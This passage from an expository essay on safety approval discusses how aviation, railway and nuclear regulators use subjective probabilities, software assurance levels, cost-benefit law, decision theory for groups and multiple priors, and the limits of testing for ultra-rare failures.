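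The FAA deals with this partly by not relying on the calculation. It counts several failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. The applicant must then assume that any single failure will happen, even one it considers a one-in-a-trillion event, and make sure that the failure would not be catastrophic.

The FAA first attached numbers to the qualitative terms in 1982, because aircraft systems were becoming more complex, and its guidance still treats the numbers as a supplement to engineering and operational judgement. Emergency lighting and some escape equipment are exempt from the probability requirements, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to determine the relevant probabilities. The FAA instead requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability. For some other quantities, such as environmental conditions, it publishes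 a list of accepted probabilities, so the applicant and the authority don't have to argue about each figure. Studies from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre support the list.

### Judgements about pilots

The numerical limits depend on the severity class, which often depends on what engineers expect the crew to do. Suppose a fault repeatedly pushes an aircraft's nose down. If the engineers assume that pilots will recognise the problem and switch off the faulty system within a few seconds, they might class the failure as major. If pilots would often react too late to save the aircraft, the failure is catastrophic. The limit then tightens from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹, a factor of 10,000, although the engineers have learned nothing new about how often the equipment fails.

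An error of this kind can matter far more than an error in a component's failure rate, where a real rate twice the estimate puts the result off by a factor of two. In 2020, after two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, the US Congress told the FAA to put more emphasis on clearly documenting failure modes and how long pilots take to respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements this instruction. Documentation lets officials see and challenge the assumption, but they may still have to judge how a surprised crew would behave.

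The European railway targets involve a similar judgement. Whether a failure has to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ depends on its "most credible unsafe consequence". If a signal wrongly shows green, an engineer might imagine a collision between two crowded trains at full speed, or a slower one between a freight train and an empty passenger train. The choice between them changes the target by a factor of a hundred.

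### What failure rate does an assurance level deliver?

In civil aviation, software developers usually follow the DO-178C standard. The standard requires more checks for higher-level software, and someone other than the developer must carry out more of them. At level C, the tests have to run every statement in the program at least once. At level A, they also have to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. These checks find mistakes, but they don't show how many are left.

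The software standard DO-178C states that developing software to a particular level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Engineers therefore cannot use a level in a safety calculation as if it were a hardware failure rate. The standard also gives no guidance on predicting reliability from facts about development, such as how quickly developers find defects, because the available methods did not give results that anyone could trust. So when an applicant calculates a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for a flight-control computer, the figure covers the computer's hardware but not mistakes in its program.

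IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, links assurance levels and failure rates more closely. For a system that works continuously, SIL 4 corresponds to between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour, and SIL 1 to between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. For systems that act only in an emergency, such as those that shut down a chemical plant, the standard uses the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails the next time it has to act. At SIL 4 this is between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

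An engineer can start from the failure rate that a system needs, find the matching SIL, and use the development methods that the standard recommends for it. But software developed this way will not necessarily achieve that rate. To find out whether it does, someone would have to collect many programs developed to SIL 4 and measure how often they fail dangerously. If the programs met the SIL 4 target of at most one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours, there would be very few failures to count.

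Experts also disagree about whether software has a failure rate. Peter Ladkin and Bev Littlewood accept that software faults are systematic, but they treat the failures as random and describe them with probabilities because nobody knows when the circumstances that trigger a fault will occur. Daniels and Tudor, who work for British software safety companies, think this usually relies on unwarranted assumptions and makes software look more reliable than it is. Even if Ladkin and Littlewood are right, the failure rate that a given SIL or aviation level delivers is unknown.

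European aviation regulators also have doubts about relying on assurance levels. Daniels and Tudor report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will not accept careful development as the only protection against an error that could disable all of an aircraft's flight controls. EASA has promoted "dissimilar" software, in which separate teams write different programs for the same task, so that one mistake is less likely to disable all the programs. EASA says it requires independence but does not insist on this solution. The FAA takes a different view, and in 2022 the two authorities were trying to agree on a common approach.

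The evidence for dissimilar software is mixed. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, programs written by different people were each very reliable but failed on the same tests much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Les Hatton later used the same data to estimate that a majority vote among three versions would still be about five to nine times more reliable than a single version. That would be a useful improvement, but converting it into an absolute failure rate requires knowing how reliable the single version was.

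Approval based on assurance levels therefore still depends on subjective probability. An assessor who accepts that SIL 4 development is "commensurate" with a target of 10⁻⁹ is relying on a belief that software developed this way is very unlikely to contain a dangerous fault. Standards committees formed that belief from experience and applied it to every applicant in advance, so an applicant cannot raise its own grade by being more confident than its competitors. But nobody has to write the belief down as a number, which makes it difficult to test.

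### Money and lives in British law

Britain kept the three-route railway method after leaving the EU, and RSSB's *Guidance on the Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation and Assessment* explains how to use it. Companies also have the broader duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, with its test of gross disproportion. If prosecutors charge a company with breaching this duty, section 40 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 again puts the burden on the company to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

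The calculation is much like the one for the ticketing backup. Suppose a safety measure costs £4 million and would certainly prevent an accident that kills ten people. The railway industry in the earlier example used a figure of £1.6 million for each death, which puts the harm at £16 million. In an ordinary cost-benefit test, the measure is worth buying if the chance of the accident is above 4/16, or 25%.

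The gross disproportion test lowers this threshold. If C is the cost of the measure, L the value of the harm, and d the number of times by which the cost must exceed the expected benefit to be grossly disproportionate, the company has to buy the measure when the probability is at least

C / (d × L)

British law does not fix a value for d. If d were 3, the threshold would be 4/(3 × 16), or about 8%. A company that puts the chance of the accident at 15% would have to pay for the measure, although an ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it. A company that puts the chance at 5% could refuse.

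For a rare accident, this probability probably depends partly on judgement. Two engineers who estimate it at 5% and 15% would reach opposite conclusions about what the law requires, just as two managers might disagree about buying a backup. The result is even harder to predict because the value of d is uncertain. Reasonable practicability therefore leaves more room for subjective probabilities than the railway and aviation targets do.

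Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, has made this comparison in recent decisions. After a collision near Salisbury, accident investigators asked it to reconsider changes to existing equipment that stops trains passing red signals. The Office of Rail and Road reports in a March 2026 letter that Network Rail repeated its signal calculations, applied its guidance on cost-benefit analysis, and decided that the changes were not reasonably practicable. Network Rail also concluded that the changes would not deal with the poor grip between wheel and rail that the investigation had identified. It used the same cost-benefit tool after a derailment in Norfolk and a collision with a fallen tree in Dundee, and both times decided to manage trackside vegetation better because the safety benefit outweighed the cost.

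These examples support the objection that business and safety decisions are not so different, since the law allows companies to weigh money against lives. European railway law allows this less openly, for example by letting a risk count as broadly acceptable when it is so small that adding another safety measure would be unreasonable. An authority that accepts such comparisons cannot reject an applicant's probability simply because the applicant also considered cost.

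Some British safety duties are absolute, so a company cannot avoid them by showing that meeting them would cost too much. At the regulator's prompting, Network Rail has separated the parts of its electrical safety programme that the law requires outright from those it has to justify as reasonably practicable. The Office of Rail and Road found in its 2025 review that companies are inconsistent in how they test what is reasonably practicable. It is now considering how cost-benefit analysis could support its inspectors' professional judgement where no established benchmark exists for managing a risk.

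The timing of the check also differs. A company that decides an extra safety measure is not reasonably practicable can often act on its own estimate straight away, unlike an applicant with a new signalling system. An inspector may challenge the company's decision later, or a court may examine it after an accident.

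## Why does one party's probability not bind another?

When an inspector puts the chance of an accident at 15% and the company puts it at 5%, neither may be able to prove the other wrong. The company can defend its estimate, but that doesn't oblige the inspector to adopt it. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes two standards that apply here. A choice is "objectively" rational if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and "subjectively" rational if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong.

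Gilboa and colleagues note that "inter-subjective" would be more precise than "objective", because their definition concerns what people can prove to each other and makes no reference to truth. A proof can use accepted scientific facts, statistical analysis, logic and the person's own stated preferences. For subjective rationality, the preferences only need to be free of contradictions.

The head of IT who buys a backup for the ticketing system has to meet only the subjective standard, while an applicant for safety approval has to convince someone else. Gilboa and colleagues do not discuss safety approval, so applying their theory to it is an inference, and the fit is imperfect.

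### Every defensible probability, or the worst one

The theory uses a set of priors, C, instead of a single prior. One can think of C as all the probabilities that someone could defend on the available evidence. If U_p(f) is the expected utility of an act f under the prior p, then f is objectively at least as good as another act g when

U_p(f) ≥ U_p(g) for every p in C

This unanimity rule often leaves two acts unranked, because some priors favour one and some the other. People still have to choose, so Gilboa and colleagues use a different rule for subjective rationality. It compares the two acts at their worst:

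min U_p(f) ≥ min U_p(g), with each minimum over all p in C

Suppose an authority must approve or refuse a new signalling system. Refusal has a value of 0. Approval brings a benefit of 1, but an accident would do 5,000 times as much harm. If p is the probability of an accident, approval has an expected value of 1 − 5,000p. Experts can defend values of p from one in a million to one in a thousand.

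| Accident probability | Value of approval | Value of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.995 | 0 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10⁻³ | −4 | 0 |

A company that puts the probability at 10⁻⁴ would go ahead if the decision were its own, because it expects a gain of 0.5. Nobody can prove it wrong, since 10⁻⁴ is one of the defensible values. The unanimity rule does not settle the choice, because approval is better at the two lower probabilities and refusal is better at the highest. An authority that uses the worst-case rule compares the expected result of approval at the highest probability, −4, with the 0 from refusal, and refuses. The company and the authority can therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agree on the benefit, the harm and the list of defensible probabilities.

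Approval breaks even when p is 2 × 10⁻⁴. If new evidence convinced everyone that p was no higher than 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, approval would be worth at least 0.25 under every remaining prior, and both rules would favour it. The applicant needs evidence that rules out the high values of p, because its own greater confidence in 10⁻⁴ gives the authority no reason to dismiss 10⁻³.

Gilboa and colleagues derive the worst-case rule partly from a principle they call Default to Certainty. Under this principle, someone who cannot prove that an uncertain option is at least as good as a certain one should take the certain one. In safety approval, this would put the burden of proof on the applicant. Gilboa and colleagues don't claim that rationality requires the principle, and they acknowledge the common objection that judging an option by its worst case is unreasonable. For example, if the benefit of the signalling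 were 4.9 instead of 1, the worst-case rule would still reject it, because approval would be worth −0.1 at the highest probability, even though it would be worth about 4.4 or more at the two lower ones.

A decision-maker can be less cautious by using a smaller set of priors. If the authority excluded every probability above 10⁻⁴, the worst case for approval would be 0.5 and it would approve. The decision then depends on who decides which probabilities are defensible. Gilboa and colleagues concede that what counts as hard evidence is "ultimately a subjective matter", and compare it to choosing a significance level for a statistical test. So an authority that follows the worst-case rule still uses its own judgement to decide which estimates to take seriously, although it doesn't have to choose one to believe.

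The theory also assumes that the outcome of refusal is certain, which is often unrealistic. If the authority refuses the new signalling, trains continue to run under the old system, which can also fail. Suppose an accident under the old system has a probability between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Refusal is then worth between −0.5 and −5, while approval is worth −4 at worst, so the worst-case rule now favours approval. The unanimity rule still ranks neither option above the other, because the new system might be at the bad end of its range while the old one is at the good end.

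European railway law doesn't always default to refusal either. Once the applicant has properly supported its declaration, the national authority bears part of the burden of persuasion if it wants more analysis.

### Can a group combine its members' beliefs?

An authority acts on behalf of many people, who disagree about how likely accidents are and about how bad they would be. It could try to combine their probabilities into one probability and their values into one set of values, and then maximise expected utility as a company does. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this is impossible under conditions that look reasonable:

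- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
- If the members all have the same beliefs, the group adopts them.
- The group never chooses an option if every member would prefer another.

The only way to combine beliefs that meets all these conditions is to make one member a "dictator", whose probabilities always become the group's. A head of IT who decides the company's probability of an outage is a dictator in this sense, and so is an authority that ignores everyone else's estimate and uses its own.

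An example shows how the conditions conflict. Suppose two members of an approval board both value the benefit of a new system at 1. One puts the chance of an accident at 10⁻⁵ and its harm at 50,000. The other puts the chance at 10⁻³ and the harm at 500. Each calculates an expected harm of 0.5, which is less than the benefit, and favours approval. If the board averages their probabilities and their values, it gets a probability of 0.000505 and a harm of 25,250. The expected harm is then about 12.8, so the board should refuse, although both members want to approve.

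In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin proved a related result for groups in which each member, and the group as a whole, satisfies Savage's axioms. He assumed that the members' beliefs and values differ enough that no member's can be reconstructed from a weighted combination of the others'. If the group has to follow every strict preference that all its members share, it must adopt one member's beliefs or one member's values. If it must also side with any member who has a preference when nobody else objects, it cannot meet all the conditions. Without the assumption about how much the members differ, other solutions may exist.

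These results cast doubt on the idea that a group should always do what all its members want. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, objects to this idea when people agree for conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some hope the bridge will end their old way of life, while others expect too little traffic to threaten it. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an outsider no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse.

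Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use a duel to make the same point. Each man values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above 5/6. If both prefer to fight, at least one of them is badly mistaken about his chance. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore require the group to respect a shared judgement only where its members agree on the relevant probabilities. The impossibility then disappears, and the group's beliefs and values are both weighted combinations of its members'.

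Safety law removes part of the difficulty by fixing some of the values in advance. When a regulation limits a certain kind of failure to once in a billion hours, board members can apply the limit without first agreeing on how bad a collision is. In a 1993 version of the 1995 paper, Mongin shows that the strictest impossibility result does not apply if everyone has the same values. The board could then combine probabilities without also combining values.

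The board would still have to choose how to combine the experts' probabilities. Suppose two experts put the accident probability at 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, and everyone accepts the earlier figures of 1 for the benefit and 5,000 for the harm. The ordinary average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴, which makes approval worth about −1.5. The geometric average, which multiplies the two probabilities and takes the square root, is 10⁻⁴, which makes approval worth 0.5. The board's decision therefore depends on which average it uses, a choice that has nothing to do with signalling.

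*Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) shows that, given some mild further conditions, a group that is to maximise expected utility and update its beliefs by Bayes' rule must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically. This is a theoretical reason to prefer the geometric formula for beliefs, but it doesn't determine how much weight each expert deserves. An applicant would want more weight on its own engineers, and somebody would have to decide whether they deserved it.

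Abandoning expected utility doesn't remove the conflict. *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle* (Zuber, 2015) extends the impossibility to a wide class of decision rules. The exception is a group whose members and decision-maker all maximise expected utility and share the same beliefs.

### What a probability leaves out

Even experts who agree on a probability can mislead an authority that simply adopts it. Mongin shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same can happen in an inspection. Suppose a level crossing has two protective devices and is dangerous only if both are faulty. Each device has a 10% chance of being faulty, independently of the other. One inspector checks the first device, another checks the second, and each tells the authority only how likely the crossing is to be dangerous.

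An inspector who finds a working device reports a 0% chance that the crossing is dangerous, while one who finds a faulty device reports 10%, because the other device is probably fine. If both inspectors report 10%, any average of their reports is also 10%. But an authority that knows how they arrived at their figures can infer that both devices are faulty and the crossing is certain to be dangerous. Each inspector would conclude the same after hearing the other's figure. The authority therefore needs to know what evidence each expert has, because the number they agree on can be far from what their combined evidence supports.

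Sharing information doesn't always produce agreement. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people with the same prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge, meaning that each knows the other's posterior, knows that the other knows this, and so on. The proof does not apply to people with different priors. The two engineers with priors of 0.9 and 0.5 for the signalling software still disagreed after seeing the same tests.

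Even if an authority tried to avoid the problem by requiring everyone to start from ignorance, their probabilities would depend on how they divided up the possibilities. An old rule, the principle of insufficient reason, gives each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n if there is no reason to favour any of them. If the possibilities are "no dangerous fault" and "at least one", the probability of a dangerous fault is 1/2. If they are "none", "exactly one" and "more than one", it is 2/3. An applicant would presumably choose the first list. The authority could give everyone the same starting point by imposing one list, but the choice of list would still be arbitrary.

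### A measurement, a belief or an argument?

Safety engineers have had a similar dispute about probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), also called probabilistic safety assessment or analysis. A PRA combines the probabilities of failures and errors into the probability of an accident. Suppose a reactor loses outside power once in ten years, and its backup cooling then fails one time in a thousand. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of severe damage from this cause about once in 10,000 years. The first number may come from records, but the second can depend on judgements about whether pumps will fail together and how a crew will behave in an emergency.

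George Apostolakis, an MIT professor who served on an advisory committee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, wrote in 1990 that probability is "always a measure of degree of belief". Flage, Aven and colleagues quote the passage in *Concerns, challenges and directions of development for the issue of representing uncertainty*. Apostolakis thought engineers distinguish between kinds of probability only for convenience when studying complicated systems. Even the number from the power records involves judgement, since someone has to decide that past conditions were similar enough to future ones.

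If all probabilities are beliefs, an authority has no reason to reject one just because it is subjective, but it still has to decide which ones to rely on. Apostolakis (2003), in *How Useful is Quantitative Risk Assessment?*, says that nobody should use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in a decision until independent experts have reviewed it. Even then, he says, decisions should be "risk-informed, not risk-based", so the authority considers the PRA alongside traditional requirements such as backup equipment and safety margins. He also argues that the uncertainties exist whether or not anyone does the analysis, in reply to critics who think they make a PRA useless.

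A reviewer needs to follow how the experts reached their numbers. Engineers developed a formal procedure for the Sizewell B reactor in Britain to make subjective probabilities easier to trace and scrutinise. Buttery and co-authors (1997) explain that such probabilities were already widely used, but that their acceptability remained questionable, mainly because experts derived them too informally.

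Apostolakis defends PRA mostly by pointing to what it has helped engineers find. One example is an early analysis of the space shuttle's power units. A traditional method had identified 313 ways things could go wrong and put 106 on a list of critical items. In the PRA, just 20 scenarios accounted for 99% of the probability of losing the crew or vehicle, and two of them weren't on the critical list. NASA could concentrate on those 20 instead of all 106.

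This is a good reason to do a PRA, but a weaker reason to compare its total with a fixed limit. If the analysts had underestimated every scenario's probability by a factor of ten, the ranking would be the same, but the shuttle might have passed a limit it should have failed. Apostolakis doesn't ask authorities to rely on the total, and is wary of numbers for software in particular. Many published models assign failure rates to software on "dubious assumptions", and Apostolakis prefers extensive testing and diverse programs. This defence of subjective probability therefore does little to help the applicant who is 99% sure of its signalling software.

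Stephen Watson also uses the subjective theory of probability but draws a different conclusion about PRA. In *The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis*, Watson (1994) argues that none of the standard philosophical theories of probability supports the common practice of treating a PRA result as a measurement of a physical property of the plant, like its weight, although PRA is useful for comparing plants with each other or with a standard. Watson suggests treating a PRA as "a tool for argument, rather than an objective representation of truth".

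On this view, a figure of 10⁻⁵ in an application is the conclusion of an argument, and the authority should judge whether that argument is persuasive. Only checking that 10⁻⁵ is below the legal limit would again treat the figure as a measurement. According to two critics, Ted Yellman and Thomas Murray, Watson suggests that different parties could produce competing PRAs. An operator might then argue for 10⁻⁵ and a group of local residents for 10⁻³, and the authority would decide between them much as a court does.

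Yellman and Murray (1995), in *Comment on ‘The meaning of probability in probabilistic safety analysis’*, call this an overreaction to the subjectivity in any complex PRA, and fear that it could lead people to think PRAs are meaningless. They interpret probability as relative frequency, and say that this interpretation also works for purely analytical models. They accept that some PRAs are better than others, but insist that a PRA should always be "a search for truth" rather than advocacy. This suggests that an authority should ask for one honest best estimate and examine how good it is.

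In *Response to Yellman & Murray's comment on ‘The meaning of probability’*, Watson (1995) denies that the argument makes PRAs meaningless and denies having argued that a PRA should measure a physical property. Watson also rejects the claim that relative frequency is the only satisfactory theory of probability.

Each approach has a practical weakness. Residents and passengers can seldom pay for a PRA of their own, so in a contest between rival analyses, only one side may be well prepared. An authority that relies on an honest search for truth has to trust an applicant with money at stake, or hire enough experts to repeat much of the work. Apostolakis's independent reviewers are a compromise, since they can challenge the applicant's analysis without producing a complete one of their own.

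The disagreement also affects what an analyst can calculate. *On a true value of risk* (Kozine, 2018) contrasts analysts who think a risk has a true but unknown value with those who think it has none. If there is a true value, an analyst can look for the best single estimate, revise it as evidence arrives, and easily compare it with a limit. If there is none, a set of probability distributions may be the only reasonable way to represent ignorance, and the result is an interval. An interval from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ includes the break-even point in the signalling example, so an authority needs a further rule, such as using the worst case, before it can decide.

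### Reporting the knowledge behind the number

Flage and colleagues think one can argue that a subjective probability is enough when the same person assesses the risk and makes the decision. The head of IT, for example, knows how much experience the 20% chance of a ticketing outage is based on. More often, though, analysts produce the number and someone else has to act on it. Flage and colleagues say that this person should receive both the probability and a description of the knowledge it is based on.

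Two identical probabilities can rest on very different knowledge. Someone might give an ordinary coin a 50% chance of landing heads, and a new device they know nothing about a 50% chance of success. Suppose their belief about the coin is as firm as if they had seen 100 heads in 200 throws, while their belief about the device is only as firm as if they had seen one success in two trials. Three heads in a row would raise the probability for the coin to 103/203, or about 51%, while three successes in a row would raise the probability for the device to 4/5, or 80%. An authority that received only the two 50% figures could not have known that one would be so much easier to change.

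Flage and colleagues describe a simple way to grade the knowledge. They call it weak if any of these is true:

- The assumptions are strong simplifications.
- Data are missing or unreliable.
- Experts disagree.
- People understand the phenomena poorly, and models are missing or predict badly.

Knowledge is strong only if the assumptions are very reasonable, reliable data are plentiful, experts broadly agree, and well-understood models predict accurately enough. Everything else is medium. The analysts also test how much the result changes when an assumption is wrong. For example, an analysis of a chemical plant might assume that leaking gas ignites immediately. The analysts would recalculate the expected number of deaths for ignition after 30 seconds and consider how likely such a delay is. If the number of deaths rises sharply and little evidence supports the assumption, the authority knows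 to ask for more work on it.

Probability intervals are another way to show weak knowledge. Suppose engineers agree that a certain fault would have a 1% chance of destroying an aircraft if the pilots reacted within 4 seconds, and a 60% chance if they took 10 seconds. The engineers disagree about how fast pilots would react, but all expect between 4 and 10 seconds. They could then agree on a range of 1% to 60% without settling that disagreement. Such a wide range may not help anyone decide. In the experience of Flage and colleagues, experts also need a lot of training to give intervals, and many don't see what they gain from giving two numbers instead of one. Flage and colleagues recommend keeping the single probability in most cases where knowledge is poor, with the description of the knowledge beside it, and adding an interval when the information justifies one.

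An authority that followed this advice could reasonably approve a system with an accident probability of 10⁻⁴ based on strong knowledge, but refuse one with a probability of 10⁻⁵ based on weak knowledge. It would need a rule for how much a weak grade counts against the probability, and Flage and colleagues do not give one. The grades may also fail to separate good applications from bad ones where failures are very rare, because almost no new system will have plenty of reliable failure data.

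An applicant also benefits from a good grade, but an authority can check whether the data exist and ask outside experts whether they agree with the assumptions.

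## Can testing replace prior belief about rare failures?

With enough data, prior beliefs hardly matter. Suppose two engineers disagree about how often a cheap sensor gives a false reading. One treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is a Beta(1,1) prior. The other expects about one false reading in ten and uses a Beta(1,9) prior. The mean of a Beta(a,b) distribution is a/(a + b), so their initial estimates are 0.5 and 0.1. They then run 100 trials and see 10 failures. Bayes' rule adds the failures to a and the successes to b, so the posterior means are 11/102 (0.108) and 11/110 (0.100), a difference too small to matter for most purposes.

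For signalling, the engineers need a failure rate per hour, and a Gamma(a,b) prior works in a similar way. Its mean is a/b, and it represents a belief about as firm as if the engineer had already seen a failures in b hours. After a test, the mean becomes

(a + failures) / (b + hours)

Suppose one engineer starts with a Gamma(1, 10⁹) prior, which has a mean of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, and another starts with Gamma(1, 10⁵), which has a mean of 10⁻⁵. The system then runs for 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, without failing. The first engineer's mean is still almost exactly 10⁻⁹, and the second's falls to 1/200,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The test reduces the ratio between their means from 10,000 to about 5,000.

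The test has so little effect because neither engineer finds the result surprising. The first had put the chance of eleven years without a failure at 99.99%, and the second had put it at 50%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) considers a similar case, in which an observer wants to conclude that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand. Under one plausible-looking prior that leads to this conclusion, the observer already gave the system a 46% chance of lasting a million hours before the test began. Under another, the chance was 49.9%. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate can conclude from the test only that the system has an even chance of lasting another thousand hours.

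### How long would the test have to be?

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without failing is e^(−λt). To have 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, engineers need a test that a system with rate λ would pass only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

| Failure rate to rule out, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one system |
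|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. A single failure during the test makes it longer still.

Confidence in this sense measures how hard the test would be for a bad system to pass. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out, this is very different from a 95% probability that the rate is below λ, which requires a prior. The two numbers agree if the prior treats all failure rates as equally likely, so prior belief can make up for an applicant's insufficient testing only if it is much more favourable than that.

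Testing many copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and they thought such systems were so expensive that engineers could rarely test more than ten copies. Engineers can run tests faster than real time for a system that receives one input a month and needs a tenth of a second to process it, but not for a flight-control computer, which handles ten or more inputs every second.

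An entire airline fleet would not provide enough evidence either. The fleet of 1,000 aircraft in the earlier example flies 50 million hours before the aircraft are ready for scrapping. If a critical system never failed in all that time, the airlines could claim with 95% confidence only that its failure rate was below 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 60 times the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure.

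Testing can settle more modest claims, such as those for some nuclear protection systems, which act only when something else has gone wrong. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) states that 99% confidence in a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 10⁻⁴ takes about 46,000. The original requirement for the primary protection software at Sizewell B was a pfd of 10⁻⁴, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant showed that 10⁻³ would be enough, and the regulators accepted that figure. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) reports that extensive testing after the reactor was licensed supported 10⁻³ with high confidence.

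These calculations assume that the test demands resemble real ones and that the testers notice every failure. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that cheaper computers have made very large simulated tests feasible, but that doubts about the test equipment matter more in such tests. Even a million passes are weak evidence of reliability if the simulator leaves out the one sequence of commands that makes the software fail.

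### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Developers usually correct the faults they find in testing, so they could try to predict future reliability from the rate of improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures in 6,380 seconds of running, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 130 failures in 74,364 seconds, it was 1,054 seconds. The program had run nearly twelve times as long but was less than four times as reliable. The faults that cause failures most often tend to show up early, so each later correction takes longer to find and brings less improvement. In a study of some large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

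Butler and Finelli fitted a simple model of this improvement to six experimental programs. Even if the model stayed accurate at very low failure rates, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A correction can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood therefore recommends treating a corrected safety-critical program as new and counting only the time it has run without failure since the last change.

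An applicant may instead point to the success of its development method. Suppose the method has produced ten systems, all of which met their targets. After n successes and no failures, an observer who had no prior opinion about the method would give the next system a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of meeting its target. Here that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. This calculation favors the applicant, because it assumes that the new system is similar to the old ones and that somebody knows the old ones met their targets.

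Using several programs written by different teams runs into the same difficulty. As with the two flight computers in the earlier example, shared causes can make joint failures about a thousand times more frequent than they would be if the programs failed independently. Butler and Finelli add that testing would probably not reveal this. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably pass without a joint failure, and the programs would seem independent.

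Mathematical proof can show that a program matches its specification, which testing cannot do for a large program. The specification may still be wrong, for example if nobody thought of a train reversing at a certain signal. Littlewood and Strigini complained in their 2011 review that nobody was collecting evidence on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

### Two opposite conclusions

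Butler and Finelli thought their results left engineers in a "terrible bind", because engineers could either lower the reliability requirements to a level that tests can confirm or give up confirming them by experiment. Littlewood and Strigini suggested designing the wider system so that nobody has to rely on extremely reliable software. British nuclear guidance did this by barring anyone from assuming a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed more protection had to have a separate system as well.

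Readers drew opposite conclusions. According to the 2011 review, some respected engineers decided that probabilities for design faults waste resources and tempt people to deceive themselves. They wanted better ways to check software, without numbers. Others thought aviation authorities had been right to certify software by how carefully people developed it, since nobody could demonstrate a rate of 10⁻⁹.

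Littlewood and Strigini reject both conclusions. The two groups disagree about which practices make dangerous failures rare enough, and they cannot settle this without comparing how likely such failures are under each. A probabilistic argument may show that there are only limited grounds for confidence in a new flight-control system. Littlewood and Strigini see this as a benefit, because the decision-makers can then refuse the system, accept the limited confidence, or set a less strict requirement for its early years. The last option would be an openly political decision about acceptable risk.

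They also deny having set a fixed limit on what can be demonstrated, although people often cite them for one of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. A reactor protection system might need only a few lines of code, while air traffic control depends on huge networks of interacting programs. Requirements have become stricter. The protection system for a proposed new British reactor needed a pfd of 10⁻⁹, whereas the Sizewell B protection system as a whole had needed 10⁻⁷ twenty years earlier.

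Littlewood and Strigini say that if they were rewriting their original paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident people should be in a claim. Much of their later work with colleagues at City University in London is about this.

### Asking for only part of a prior

An engineer who is 99% sure that a system meets its target has stated only one point of a prior. A complete prior would also give the probability that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸, below 10⁻⁷ and so on. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues say experts find it hard to give even one or two such probabilities. Their approach, now known as conservative Bayesian inference, uses only the part of the prior the expert can state and assumes the worst about the rest.

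Suppose an assessor has a confidence of p_L that a system's pfd is no higher than q_L, and is certain that it is no higher than q_H. The worst prior that fits this description puts a probability of p_L on exactly q_L and the rest on exactly q_H. The chance of failure on the next demand is therefore at most

p_L × q_L + (1 − p_L) × q_H

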